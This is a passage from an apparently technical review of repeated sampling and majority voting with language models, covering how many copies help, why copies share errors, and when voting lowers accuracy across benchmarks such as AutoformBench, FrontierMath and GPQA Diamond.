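| 1 to 4 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 to 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 to 14 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 to 19 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 27 | 5 | 1 |

Many of the failed runs produced no answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered in 42% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 69%, so some of the gain from extra runs may have come from making up for runs that never finished rather than from new mathematical ideas.

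*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can read a competitive programming problem and write a formal specification, a precise statement of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The agent can spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on each problem. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% of the 581 problems in three separate runs. It solved 439 problems (75.6%) in at least one run and 202 in all three. The published totals imply that it solved about 90 problems in only one run and 147 in two.

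The agents in *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) were far more consistent. They had to prove theorems from 24 advanced mathematical texts in Lean, with a limit of $200 per theorem. On a panel of 72 theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43, 44 and 43 in three runs, and 45 in at least one run. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 38, 36 and 38, and 39 in at least one run. For each model, 69 of the 72 theorems had the same result in all three runs.

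| Benchmark and model | Runs | Average single run | At least one run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, GPT-5.5 | 20 | 52% | 75% | 27% |
| Leipzig, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15% | 44% | 1% |
| Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | 57% | 76% | 35% |
| AutoformBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| AutoformBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3 | 52% | 54% | 50% |

The difference between the last two benchmarks probably comes from the feedback an agent gets during a run. An AutoformBench agent can test a proof in Lean any number of times, and Lean accepts only a complete one. One run is already a long series of reliably checked attempts, and if it fails after $200 of work, another run usually fails too. A Verus-SpecGym agent gets only three sample tests, all with valid inputs and correct outputs. The hidden tests also include invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The agent can't tell whether its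 specification wrongly accepts these, so whether the specification rejects them varies from run to run.

The same difference appears when researchers remove the feedback. Of the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could work in a loop with Lean and 6 when it had to answer in one reply.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared feedback with repetition in *CAM-Bench*, using textbook exercises in applied mathematics, again as Lean proofs. GPT-5.4 solved 2.96% of the 778 exercises with one attempt and 11.70% with up to 32. If every exercise had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, 32 attempts would have solved about 62%. When the model could get feedback from the compiler and use a search tool for up to 40 turns, it solved 44.00%.

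Two things weaken that comparison. The loop used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, while the models with 32 attempts averaged between 0.26 and 0.70 million. The paper also describes the 32 attempts as independent in one place and as successive turns of a single repair run in another, so the rise from 2.96% to 11.70% may not measure the gain from running separate copies.

### Runs that fail in the same place

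Repeated runs would help more if each took a different approach. Arnal and colleagues read the successful proofs to check whether they did. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42 theorems in all three runs, and for 38 of them the three proofs followed the same central argument. The same was true of 34 of the 36 theorems that Gemini 3.7 Flash solved in all three runs. The Lean code, however, differed considerably between runs. In one case, all the runs used the same chain of ideas from the combinatorialist Richard Stanley but expressed it in markedly different programs.

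The comparison covers only successes, but it suggests how repeated failures happen. If nearly every run tries the same argument and that argument fails, the chance p that a run succeeds is close to zero, even when the model can produce another argument that would work. More samples at the usual settings will mostly be rewordings of the failed argument.

*The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (Cazenave, 2026), a study from outside language modeling, shows what the failures look like. It used 100 parallel search processes, or workers, to design RNA molecules. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building blocks that pair up and fold, and the task is to find a chain that folds into a given shape. Each worker tries random designs and gradually favors the choices that worked best. Software predicts how a design will fold, so the program can list exactly which pairs are missing and which should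 not be there.

The formula $1-(1-p)^N$, which gives the chance that at least one of N independent workers succeeds when each has probability p of success, fit the easy puzzles well. On hard puzzles, independent workers reached the same partial designs and got stuck on the same faults. On one puzzle, seven of the leading designs differed from one another in 2.9% to 10.5% of their building blocks, but all seven were missing the same four pairs and had the same extra pair.

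Cazenave concludes that the workers do not fail independently. Strictly, they are independent once the puzzle is fixed, as separate runs of a language model are, and the formula holds with that puzzle's own p. The workers get stuck because the search method leads them all to the same dead end, so p is tiny on such a puzzle. Results on easy puzzles do not reveal this.

His remedy was to let the workers share a list of the best designs, with at most one design for each set of faults. In a test on one puzzle, a run without this rule came within five pairs of the target after 22 minutes and had not improved after more than five and a half hours. The run with the rule took 70 minutes to get that close but was within two pairs after about two and a half hours. Each figure comes from a single run. Because all the workers build on one list, they can also get stuck together. On the same puzzle, one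 run stayed one pair short of the target for more than 34 hours.

A language model's answers rarely come with such a list of faults. A failing test or an unproved step in a Lean file is similar, and an operator could likewise use it to tell a new copy which failure to avoid. None of the language-model studies above did this.

### More runs or a newer model

Developers replace their models every few months, so an operator with a hard problem can often choose between running the current model many times and waiting for the next one. FrontierMath has the longest record comparing the two.

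FrontierMath Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, two of which are public, and Epoch tests models on the other 48. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 in each of two runs and eight in total, and all models together had solved nine by then. Later models and further runs had raised that total to 13 when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, including four that no earlier run had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort together solved 38% of the tier, the same share as one run of GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computation. One of the ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, which brought the total to 20 of 48.

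One run of GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. A few months earlier, 32 runs of GPT-5 had together solved 46% of the problems, 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent had solved 49%, and all the October 2025 runs combined had solved 57%. A run of the Pro model costs more than a run of GPT-5. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has all 290 of these problems and most of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

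These Tier 4 counts predate Epoch's June 2026 corrections, so some of the 28 problems that no run had solved may have been faulty. If 42% of the 48 problems were faulty and all of those were among the 28, only eight sound problems would remain unsolved. Scores on the corrected set can't be compared directly with earlier scores.

AutoformBench allows the same comparison without faulty keys. On its full set of 341 theorems, with one run each, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201 and GPT-6 Astra solved 281. On the panel of 72, the two extra runs of GPT-5.6 Sol added only one theorem to its best single run. The eight other models together solved only one theorem that Astra missed. Running all nine models cost about $125,600, and 62% of that went to runs that failed.

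On Verus-SpecGym, a single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the problems, slightly more than three runs of GPT-5.3-Codex did. The two models solved different problems often enough that a mixture did better than either. One run each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 together solved 486 problems, or 84%.

The Leipzig questions give the most support to running more copies. After ten models had tried each question once and three had tried it 20 times, 16 of the 100 questions were still unsolved. GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, versions that think for much longer, then together solved all but two of the 16 with three runs each. In September 2026, newer models tried all the questions once, and GPT-6 Astra solved 91, compared with 75 for GPT-5.5 over 20 runs.

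Access to tools explains part of that gain. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code. When it could only search the web, at a slightly lower effort setting, it solved 68, fewer than GPT-5.5's 75. The questions had also been public since June, and Stump and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen related papers in training. Four questions went unsolved in the September round, when each model had one attempt. Weaker models had solved two of those four in May, when they had 20 attempts.

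## Taking a vote among copies

Most questions have no checker. For these, the simplest way to choose among N answers is self-consistency, which returns the most common answer.

### The procedure and the jury theorem

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer.
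2. Sample N outputs at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Take the final answer from each output, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

If $a_i$ is the final answer of copy i, the vote returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays. It also relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same final answer more often than faulty ones do.

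The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. It assumes that there are two possible answers, that the voters are independent, and that each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. For an odd number of voters, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

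If independent voters are each correct with probability p, and p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows. At p = 0.6 it is 65% with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. At p = 0.51 it is only 58% with 101 voters. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct. At p = 0.4 the probability is 35% with 3 voters, 25% with 11 and 2% with 101.

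The reversal is easiest to see by adding two voters at a time. Suppose 2M − 1 voters have voted and two more join. They can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers choose the other side. The chance that they turn a wrong majority into a right one, minus the chance of the opposite, is

$$\binom{2M-1}{M}\,[p(1-p)]^M\,(2p-1)$$

Its sign depends only on whether p is above one half. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for language models.

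Copies of one model satisfy these assumptions on a single problem but not across a benchmark. A model with an average accuracy of 60% might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case a vote of any size also scores 60%. Because copies tend to fail on the same problems, a vote among N copies is equivalent to a vote among fewer than N independent voters.

### What a vote returns as N grows

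Most questions have more than two possible answers. By the law of large numbers, as N grows, the share of votes for each answer a approaches $q_a$, the probability that one copy gives that answer. The vote therefore returns the model's most likely answer, called the mode. Let w be the probability of the most common wrong answer. With enough votes, the model solves the problem if p > w, even if p is below one half, and fails if p < w.

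With p = 0.3, a large vote therefore succeeds if the other 70% of the model's answers are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, at 7% each. It fails if half of all the model's answers are the same wrong one. Chen, Davis and colleagues found both outcomes when GPT-3.5 judged claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost always get that claim wrong.

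The gap between p and w decides how many votes it takes to find the mode. By the normal approximation, the right answer leads a given rival with 95% probability once N reaches about

$$N \approx 2.7\,\frac{p+w-(p-w)^2}{(p-w)^2}$$

With p = 0.3, that is about 16 votes for w = 0.07 and about 590 for w = 0.25. The number is higher still if several rival answers are equally common.

In the 100-problem example, p was 0.9 for 50 problems, 0.1 for 30 and 0 for 20. The result of a vote depends on the wrong answers that copies give to the 30 problems where p was 0.1. The table gives the expected number of problems solved in two extreme cases, with ties broken at random.

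| Copies | Perfect checker | Vote, every wrong answer different | Vote, every wrong answer the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

If the copies' wrong answers differ from one another, the vote eventually solves as many problems as a checker would, but it needs more copies. If the copies tend to give the same wrong answer, the number of problems solved approaches 50 as copies are added. The chance of solving each of the 30 problems in the middle group then falls from 10% to zero, which offsets part of the gain on the easy problems.

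A record of which attempts were right is therefore not enough to predict how accurate a vote would have been. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, used 1.4 million stored outputs from recent reasoning models to compute the highest and lowest voting accuracy compatible with such records. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, this range shrank by more than half when they also used the number of answer options and the number of outputs without an answer.

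### Early results with up to 40 votes

Wang and colleagues tested four language models from Google and OpenAI on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks. For each question, they compared a vote among 40 samples with a single answer at temperature zero, averaging the voting results over ten runs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after voting on four of the tasks. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra problems, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and the letters task is to give the last letters of four words.

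| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 65.8 → 70.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 |

The two strongest models gained the most on grade-school mathematics. The two weakest gained nothing on the letters task, which they could barely do. On LaMDA, accuracy rose with every increase from 1 to 40 samples, but Wang and colleagues advise starting with 5 or 10 because the gains shrink quickly.

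Some of the first few votes only make up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with its temperature-zero answer, 19.7% with one random sample, and 24.9% with a vote among five samples. The votes also need to come from varied reasoning. On GSM8K, voting among 40 temperature-zero answers to reordered prompts raised LaMDA's score from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while voting among 40 random samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%.

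In 2024, Li and colleagues mainly varied the number of copies. They ran up to 40 copies of each of three models, and ran GPT-4 once for comparison. Their tests included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; a chess task that asks for the state of a game after a series of moves; and HumanEval, the programming problems OpenAI published with Codex.

| Task | Llama2-13B, 1 → 40 copies | Llama2-70B, 1 → 40 copies | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 → 40 copies | GPT-4, 1 copy |
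|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35 → 59% | 54 → 74% | 73 → 85% | 88% |
| MATH | 3 → 9% | 5 → 11% | 29 → 39% | 40% |
| MMLU | 42 → 51% | 55 → 60% | 59 → 70% | 77% |
| Chess | 14 → 18% | 12 → 13% | 51 → 55% | 65% |
| HumanEval | 14 → 18% | 24 → 33% | 67 → 73% | 88% |

Voting helped in every case, but the claim that a group of weaker copies matches a stronger model holds only in some. The table allows 15 comparisons between 40 copies of one model and a single copy of the next model to its right. The 40 copies win five, two of those by a single point. On GSM8K, Llama2-13B roughly matched the next model with 15 copies, and Llama2-70B and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so with 15 to 20. On programming, the weaker group always lost by at least six points.

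Li and colleagues also report that voting helps more on harder tasks. For Llama2-13B, 40 copies raised accuracy by 69% of its starting value on GSM8K and by 200% on MATH, the harder benchmark. In percentage points, however, accuracy rose more on GSM8K, by 24 points compared with 6 on MATH.

In their controlled experiment, which is more informative, GPT-3.5 had to add up products of random whole numbers and say which of K intervals contained the sum. As the numbers grew larger, the gain from voting first rose and then shrank. This is probably because easy sums leave little room for improvement, while answers to very hard ones are close to random, so the right interval no longer gets clearly more votes than the others. A coarser question has fewer wrong answers to compete with the right one. When K was 32, asking first which of 8 wide intervals contained the sum, and then which of the narrower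 ones inside it, raised accuracy from 21% to 31%.

### How the average can rise while most questions get worse

All of these results are averages over benchmarks. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting affects accuracy on each question. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models without reasoning training, each answered the 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as harmed if a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than one random sample.

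| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions harmed by voting | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting made the models worse on most questions but slightly better on average, because the gains, though fewer, were larger. Suppose that p, the chance that one sample is right, is 0.2 on 60 questions where the most common answer is wrong, and 0.6 on another 40. One sample per question gets 12 + 24 = 36 right on average. A large vote gets the 40 right and the 60 wrong, so it lowers accuracy on 60% of the questions but raises the average by four points.

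The limit of a vote as copies are added also explains the sizes of the gains and losses in the table. If the right answer to a question is not the most common one, p is below 50%, so voting can't lower accuracy on that question by more than 50 points. With four options, the right answer can be the most common one with p barely above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points.

Bahuguna fixed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions before testing them on the other 151. He predicted that voting would harm at least a third of those 151, and it harmed 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average on them stayed at 31.8%. The share of harmed questions overstates how much an operator would lose, because a question that falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one that falls from 47%.

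The two models are also well suited to producing the effect. Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPQA's question writers designed the wrong options to be plausible. A better model can't show harm on this scale, because a single sample fails at least half the time on any question where the right answer isn't the model's most common one. A model with an average accuracy of 90% can therefore have at most about 20% such questions. The study doesn't establish how many a stronger model has in practice. Bahuguna tried three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two often used up their output limit before answering, and raising the limit cost more than the budget allowed.

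In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights. Each size ran in both modes on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right averaged 36.9% without reasoning and 13.6% with it. Reasoning therefore leaves far fewer problems for a vote to get wrong, although the remaining wrong answers match each other more often.

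Reasoning models have less to gain from voting. Across eight models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a vote among eight copies added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The reasoning models already scored above 94%, and both groups closed about a quarter of the distance to 100%.

### When more votes lower the average

Chen, Davis and colleagues found that average accuracy can fall with more calls. They ran GPT-3.5 on four benchmarks, including the 500 claims in AVERITEC, where accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls per claim increased from 2 to 1,000.

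They explain this with a benchmark of two kinds of questions, each with two possible answers. A share α of the questions is easy, with a success probability $p_1$ above one half, and the rest are hard, with $p_2$ below one half. Extra votes help on the easy questions and hurt on the hard ones, and the two effects work at different speeds. With half the questions at 0.85 and half at 0.4, the jury formula gives:

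| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 101 | ~100% | 2% | 51% |

Accuracy on the easy questions is close to its limit after a few votes, while the hard questions keep getting worse for a hundred. In general, the average rises and then falls when $p_1$ is further from one half than $p_2$ and there are enough easy questions for the first votes to help. (The paper's theorem states the condition on α the wrong way round, but its own formula for the change from N to N + 2 votes gives this version.) The best number of votes is then about

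$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

which is about 4 in the example. If $p_1$ is instead closer to one half than $p_2$, accuracy can fall first and recover later.

Adding votes doesn't always visibly lower the average on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Bahuguna's questions were such a mixture, but Qwen's average on the 151 test questions stayed within about half a point from 1 vote to 64. Li and colleagues saw steady improvement on all their tasks, but they stopped at 40 copies, and several of the tasks have numerical answers, so mistakes can be spread over many values, while AVERITEC has only four possible verdicts.

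Taking a vote among five samples can lower the accuracy of very small models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a vote of five samples with one temperature-zero answer, using two models with at most about a billion weights. They tested each model at two levels of numerical precision on GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight cases and lowered it by 3 points in the eighth. That loss is weak evidence that voting hurts, because the vote lost 14 right answers and gained 8 on 200 problems, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

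The more reliable result is that voting turned right answers into wrong ones on 3% to 10.5% of the problems in every case. In 80% to 90% of those losses, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Yang and colleagues conclude that drawing more samples is not the obvious remedy. But two votes out of five can't show which answer the model gives most often. More samples would correct the losses where that answer is right, while on the rest the vote would settle on a wrong answer.

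### Deciding when to stop

A vote only estimates the model's most common answer, so an operator can stop sampling once that answer is clear. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* describes a widely used rule for this, Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. It draws samples one at a time and counts the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and the runner-up, $v_2$. Let θ be the probability that a vote for one of these two answers goes to the leader. If every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, then after the votes θ follows a beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$. Sampling stops when the probability that θ is above one half passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, four votes are enough if they all agree (96.9%), but a single dissenting vote raises the requirement to six against one (96.5%).

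Later methods refine this. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) replaces the uniform starting assumption with one based on what the model did on similar problems, and reaches similar accuracy with fewer samples. For copies that run at the same time, *MARS* (2026) determines when the outcome has stabilized even though some copies are still writing.

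These rules find the most common answer with fewer samples, but they don't show whether that answer is right. Bahuguna tested one such rule on GPQA Diamond. It drew eight samples, returned the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise held the full vote of 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always using 64 votes, and the rule used 63% and 71% as many samples, respectively. Bahuguna estimates that if an operator knew the best number of votes for each question, accuracy would be roughly 10 to 14 points above that of a single sample. The rule achieved almost none of that gain beyond what the full vote already provided.

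Voting failed because agreement among samples was a poor sign of correctness. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right 52.5% of the time. At the same level of agreement, Llama's answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least (30.4%).

Weighting votes by the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Bahuguna compared the probability Qwen gave to the letter it wrote with that of the next-best letter. Even samples that disagreed with the majority typically favored their own letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weights changed the winner on only 1.5% of problems, and the new winner was right 56.3% of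 the time.

An operator who has some questions with known answers can choose one N for a whole benchmark. Chen, Davis and colleagues fitted their model of the accuracy curve to AVERITEC results at six numbers of calls, from 2 to 100, and it closely predicted accuracy at other numbers of calls. Choosing N separately for each new question, from a few samples and without known answers, is much harder. Bahuguna built an estimator for this on the same ideas, but its apparent advantage over a simple baseline did not hold up when Bahuguna reran the comparison with 20 different random seeds.

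## Why copies make the same mistakes

Runs of a model on any one problem are independent. Their results are correlated only across many problems, where copies tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

### Independent on one problem, correlated across many

A problem is like a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, where p is the chance that one attempt by the model solves the problem. Suppose a bag holds some coins that mostly land heads and others that mostly land tails, and someone draws one without looking and tosses it twice. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but if it lands heads, the coin is probably one that favors heads, so the second toss will probably land heads too.

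The size of the correlation follows from this. Pick a problem at random from a benchmark and give it to two copies. Each copy is right with probability μ, the average of p over the benchmark. On a problem with a given p, both copies are right with probability p², so over the whole benchmark they are both right with a probability equal to the average of p². Two unrelated voters with accuracy μ would both be right with probability μ². The difference between the average of p² and μ² is the variance of p. Dividing it by μ(1 − μ), the variance of one copy's right-or-wrong result, gives the error correlation:

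$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

ρ is 0 if p is the same for every problem, and 1 if every p is either 0 or 1. The formula applies to copies that work separately, because discussion also creates correlation.

In the 100-problem example, p was 0.9 for 50 problems, 0.1 for 30 and 0 for 20, so μ is 0.48 and the average of p² is 0.408. Two copies are therefore both right on 40.8% of the problems, whereas two unrelated voters with the same average accuracy would both be right on 23%. The variance of p is 0.178 and ρ is about 0.71.

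A benchmark's ρ can also be calculated from its coverage. A second copy adds the problems that it solves and the first copy misses. On average, their share of the benchmark is the mean of p(1 − p), which equals μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). In the example, the second copy adds 7.2 problems to the first copy's 48. The formula gives the following values of ρ for the repeated runs in earlier sections.

| Benchmark and model | One run solves | ρ | 1/ρ |
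|---|---|---|---|
| AutoformBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 | 29% | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, ChatGPT Agent | 28% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex | 57% | 0.45 | 2.2 |

On AutoformBench, where agents can check their proofs as they work, almost every theorem has a p close to 0 or 1. Faulty problems probably raise the FrontierMath values, because a problem that no run can solve widens the spread of p.

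### What the effective number of copies measures

Suppose N copies attempt a random problem and an observer records the share that are right. If the copies were independent, the variance of that share would be μ(1 − μ)/N. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The effective number of copies is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

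$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent votes never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N becomes. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a study of voting in a mathematics competition, gives the example of ρ = 0.3, where eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. With the ρ of 0.71 from the 100-problem example, ten copies are equivalent to 1.35 independent ones and a hundred to 1.40.

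These numbers do not limit coverage. With a perfect checker, a hundred copies solve about 80 of the 100 problems in the example, although their effective number is only 1.4. Two independent copies, each with a 48% chance on every problem, would solve 73. The hundred copies do better because the checker needs only one correct answer, and a hundred attempts almost always produce one when p = 0.1. The correlation determines exactly how much the second copy adds, but the gain from the hundredth depends on how many problems have a small p.

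The effective number is also only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions where p is 0.55 for half and 0.95 for the other half, μ is 0.75, ρ is about 0.21, and the effective number can't exceed 4.7. Five independent voters with 75% accuracy would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time, but a very large vote among the copies gets every question right, because p is above one half on all of them.

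ρ also does not depend on which wrong answers the copies give. In the 100-problem example, a large vote solves 80 problems if the wrong answers all differ and 50 if they are all the same, but ρ is 0.71 in both cases. People use "correlated errors" to mean both failing on the same problems and giving the same wrong answer, and how well voting works depends heavily on the second.

### Measuring how often wrong answers match

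The collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same wrong answer. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose that five of eight samples are wrong, three answering 12 and two answering 15. Then C is (3·2 + 2·1)/(5·4) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all five wrong answers were the same and 0 if they were all different. Guessing evenly among the wrong options gives a C of 1/3 on four-option questions and 1/9 on ten-option questions, so values of C for different answer formats are not directly comparable.

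The index constrains the result of a large vote, which returns the model's most common answer. Let s be the share of wrong answers that go to the most common wrong one. With many samples, C is the sum of the squared shares of all the wrong answers, so it is at least s² and at most s. That puts s between C and √C. The vote succeeds when p > (1 − p)s, so it is certain to succeed if

$$p > \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1+\sqrt{C}}$$

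and certain to fail if p < C/(1 + C). On a problem with C = 0.26, a large vote always succeeds once p exceeds 34% and always fails when p is below 21%. With C = 0.77 the two thresholds are 47% and 44%, so the right answer needs almost half of the votes.

Althoubi used the index to compare Qwen3 with and without reasoning. In all ten comparisons, its wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning. Althoubi collected 74,944 samples from eight models, and half of them came from the two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions with numerical answers, and MMLU-Pro has ten-option questions on many subjects.

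| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off → on | 32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

If reasoning made no difference, all ten comparisons would show an increase by chance about one time in a thousand. Althoubi notes that this figure overstates the evidence because the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights. The 95% interval for the difference also includes zero in four of the ten.

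The two modes also fail on different sets of problems. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 25 problems with reasoning and to 117 without it. Those 25 are presumably harder, and harder problems might lead to more uniform mistakes in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. This excluded AMC with the larger model, which had shown the largest difference, because only seven problems qualified. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine remaining comparisons, and the median increase barely changed, from 0.133 to 0.124.

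Althoubi's count of different answers is weaker evidence. Across MATH-500, the smaller model produced 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. Higher accuracy alone must explain part of that drop, since a model that is right more often gives fewer wrong answers.

In a vote, more frequent collisions hurt most when the right answer has only a minority of the samples. In those cases, the right answer won 9.8% of the time for the four reasoning models in the study and 14.4% of the time for the four others. The difference is in the expected direction but may be due to chance (p = 0.10). But such problems are 2.7 times less common with reasoning, which roughly offsets the effect of the collisions.

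The offset varies by benchmark. The number of such problems fell by a factor of about 5 on AIME but only 1.4 on GPQA Diamond, where the collision index was also among the highest. Even with reasoning, the smaller Qwen3 got fewer than half of its samples right on 34% of the GPQA questions. Shared wrong answers are likely to cause the most trouble on multiple-choice questions of this kind.

### Agreement among strong models

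In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models that make very few errors on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the American entrance exam for law schools. Each model answered every question five times, and Ku took a vote among its answers. On the 77 questions of the official April 2025 test, GPT-5 scored 97.4% both with its first answer and with the vote. Ku explains that frontier models usually repeat the same wrong answer in all five samples, which a vote cannot correct.

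However, GPT-5 made only two errors on this short test, so voting could have raised its score by at most two questions. Ku also tested the models on 1,037 older LSAT questions. The results below for the six larger models come from the published accuracies and counts for those questions.

| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected by vote | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 3 |
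| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 11 | 7 |

The vote raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The gain is small in percentage points, and Ku calls gains of this size negligible, but it removed almost two thirds of GPT-5's errors. Most of its first errors were therefore slips that the other copies did not repeat. Ku's description fits the errors that remained after the vote, and it fits QwQ-32B, which kept 46 of its 57 first errors. The older questions may have appeared in the models' training data, which could have made the right answers easier to recover.

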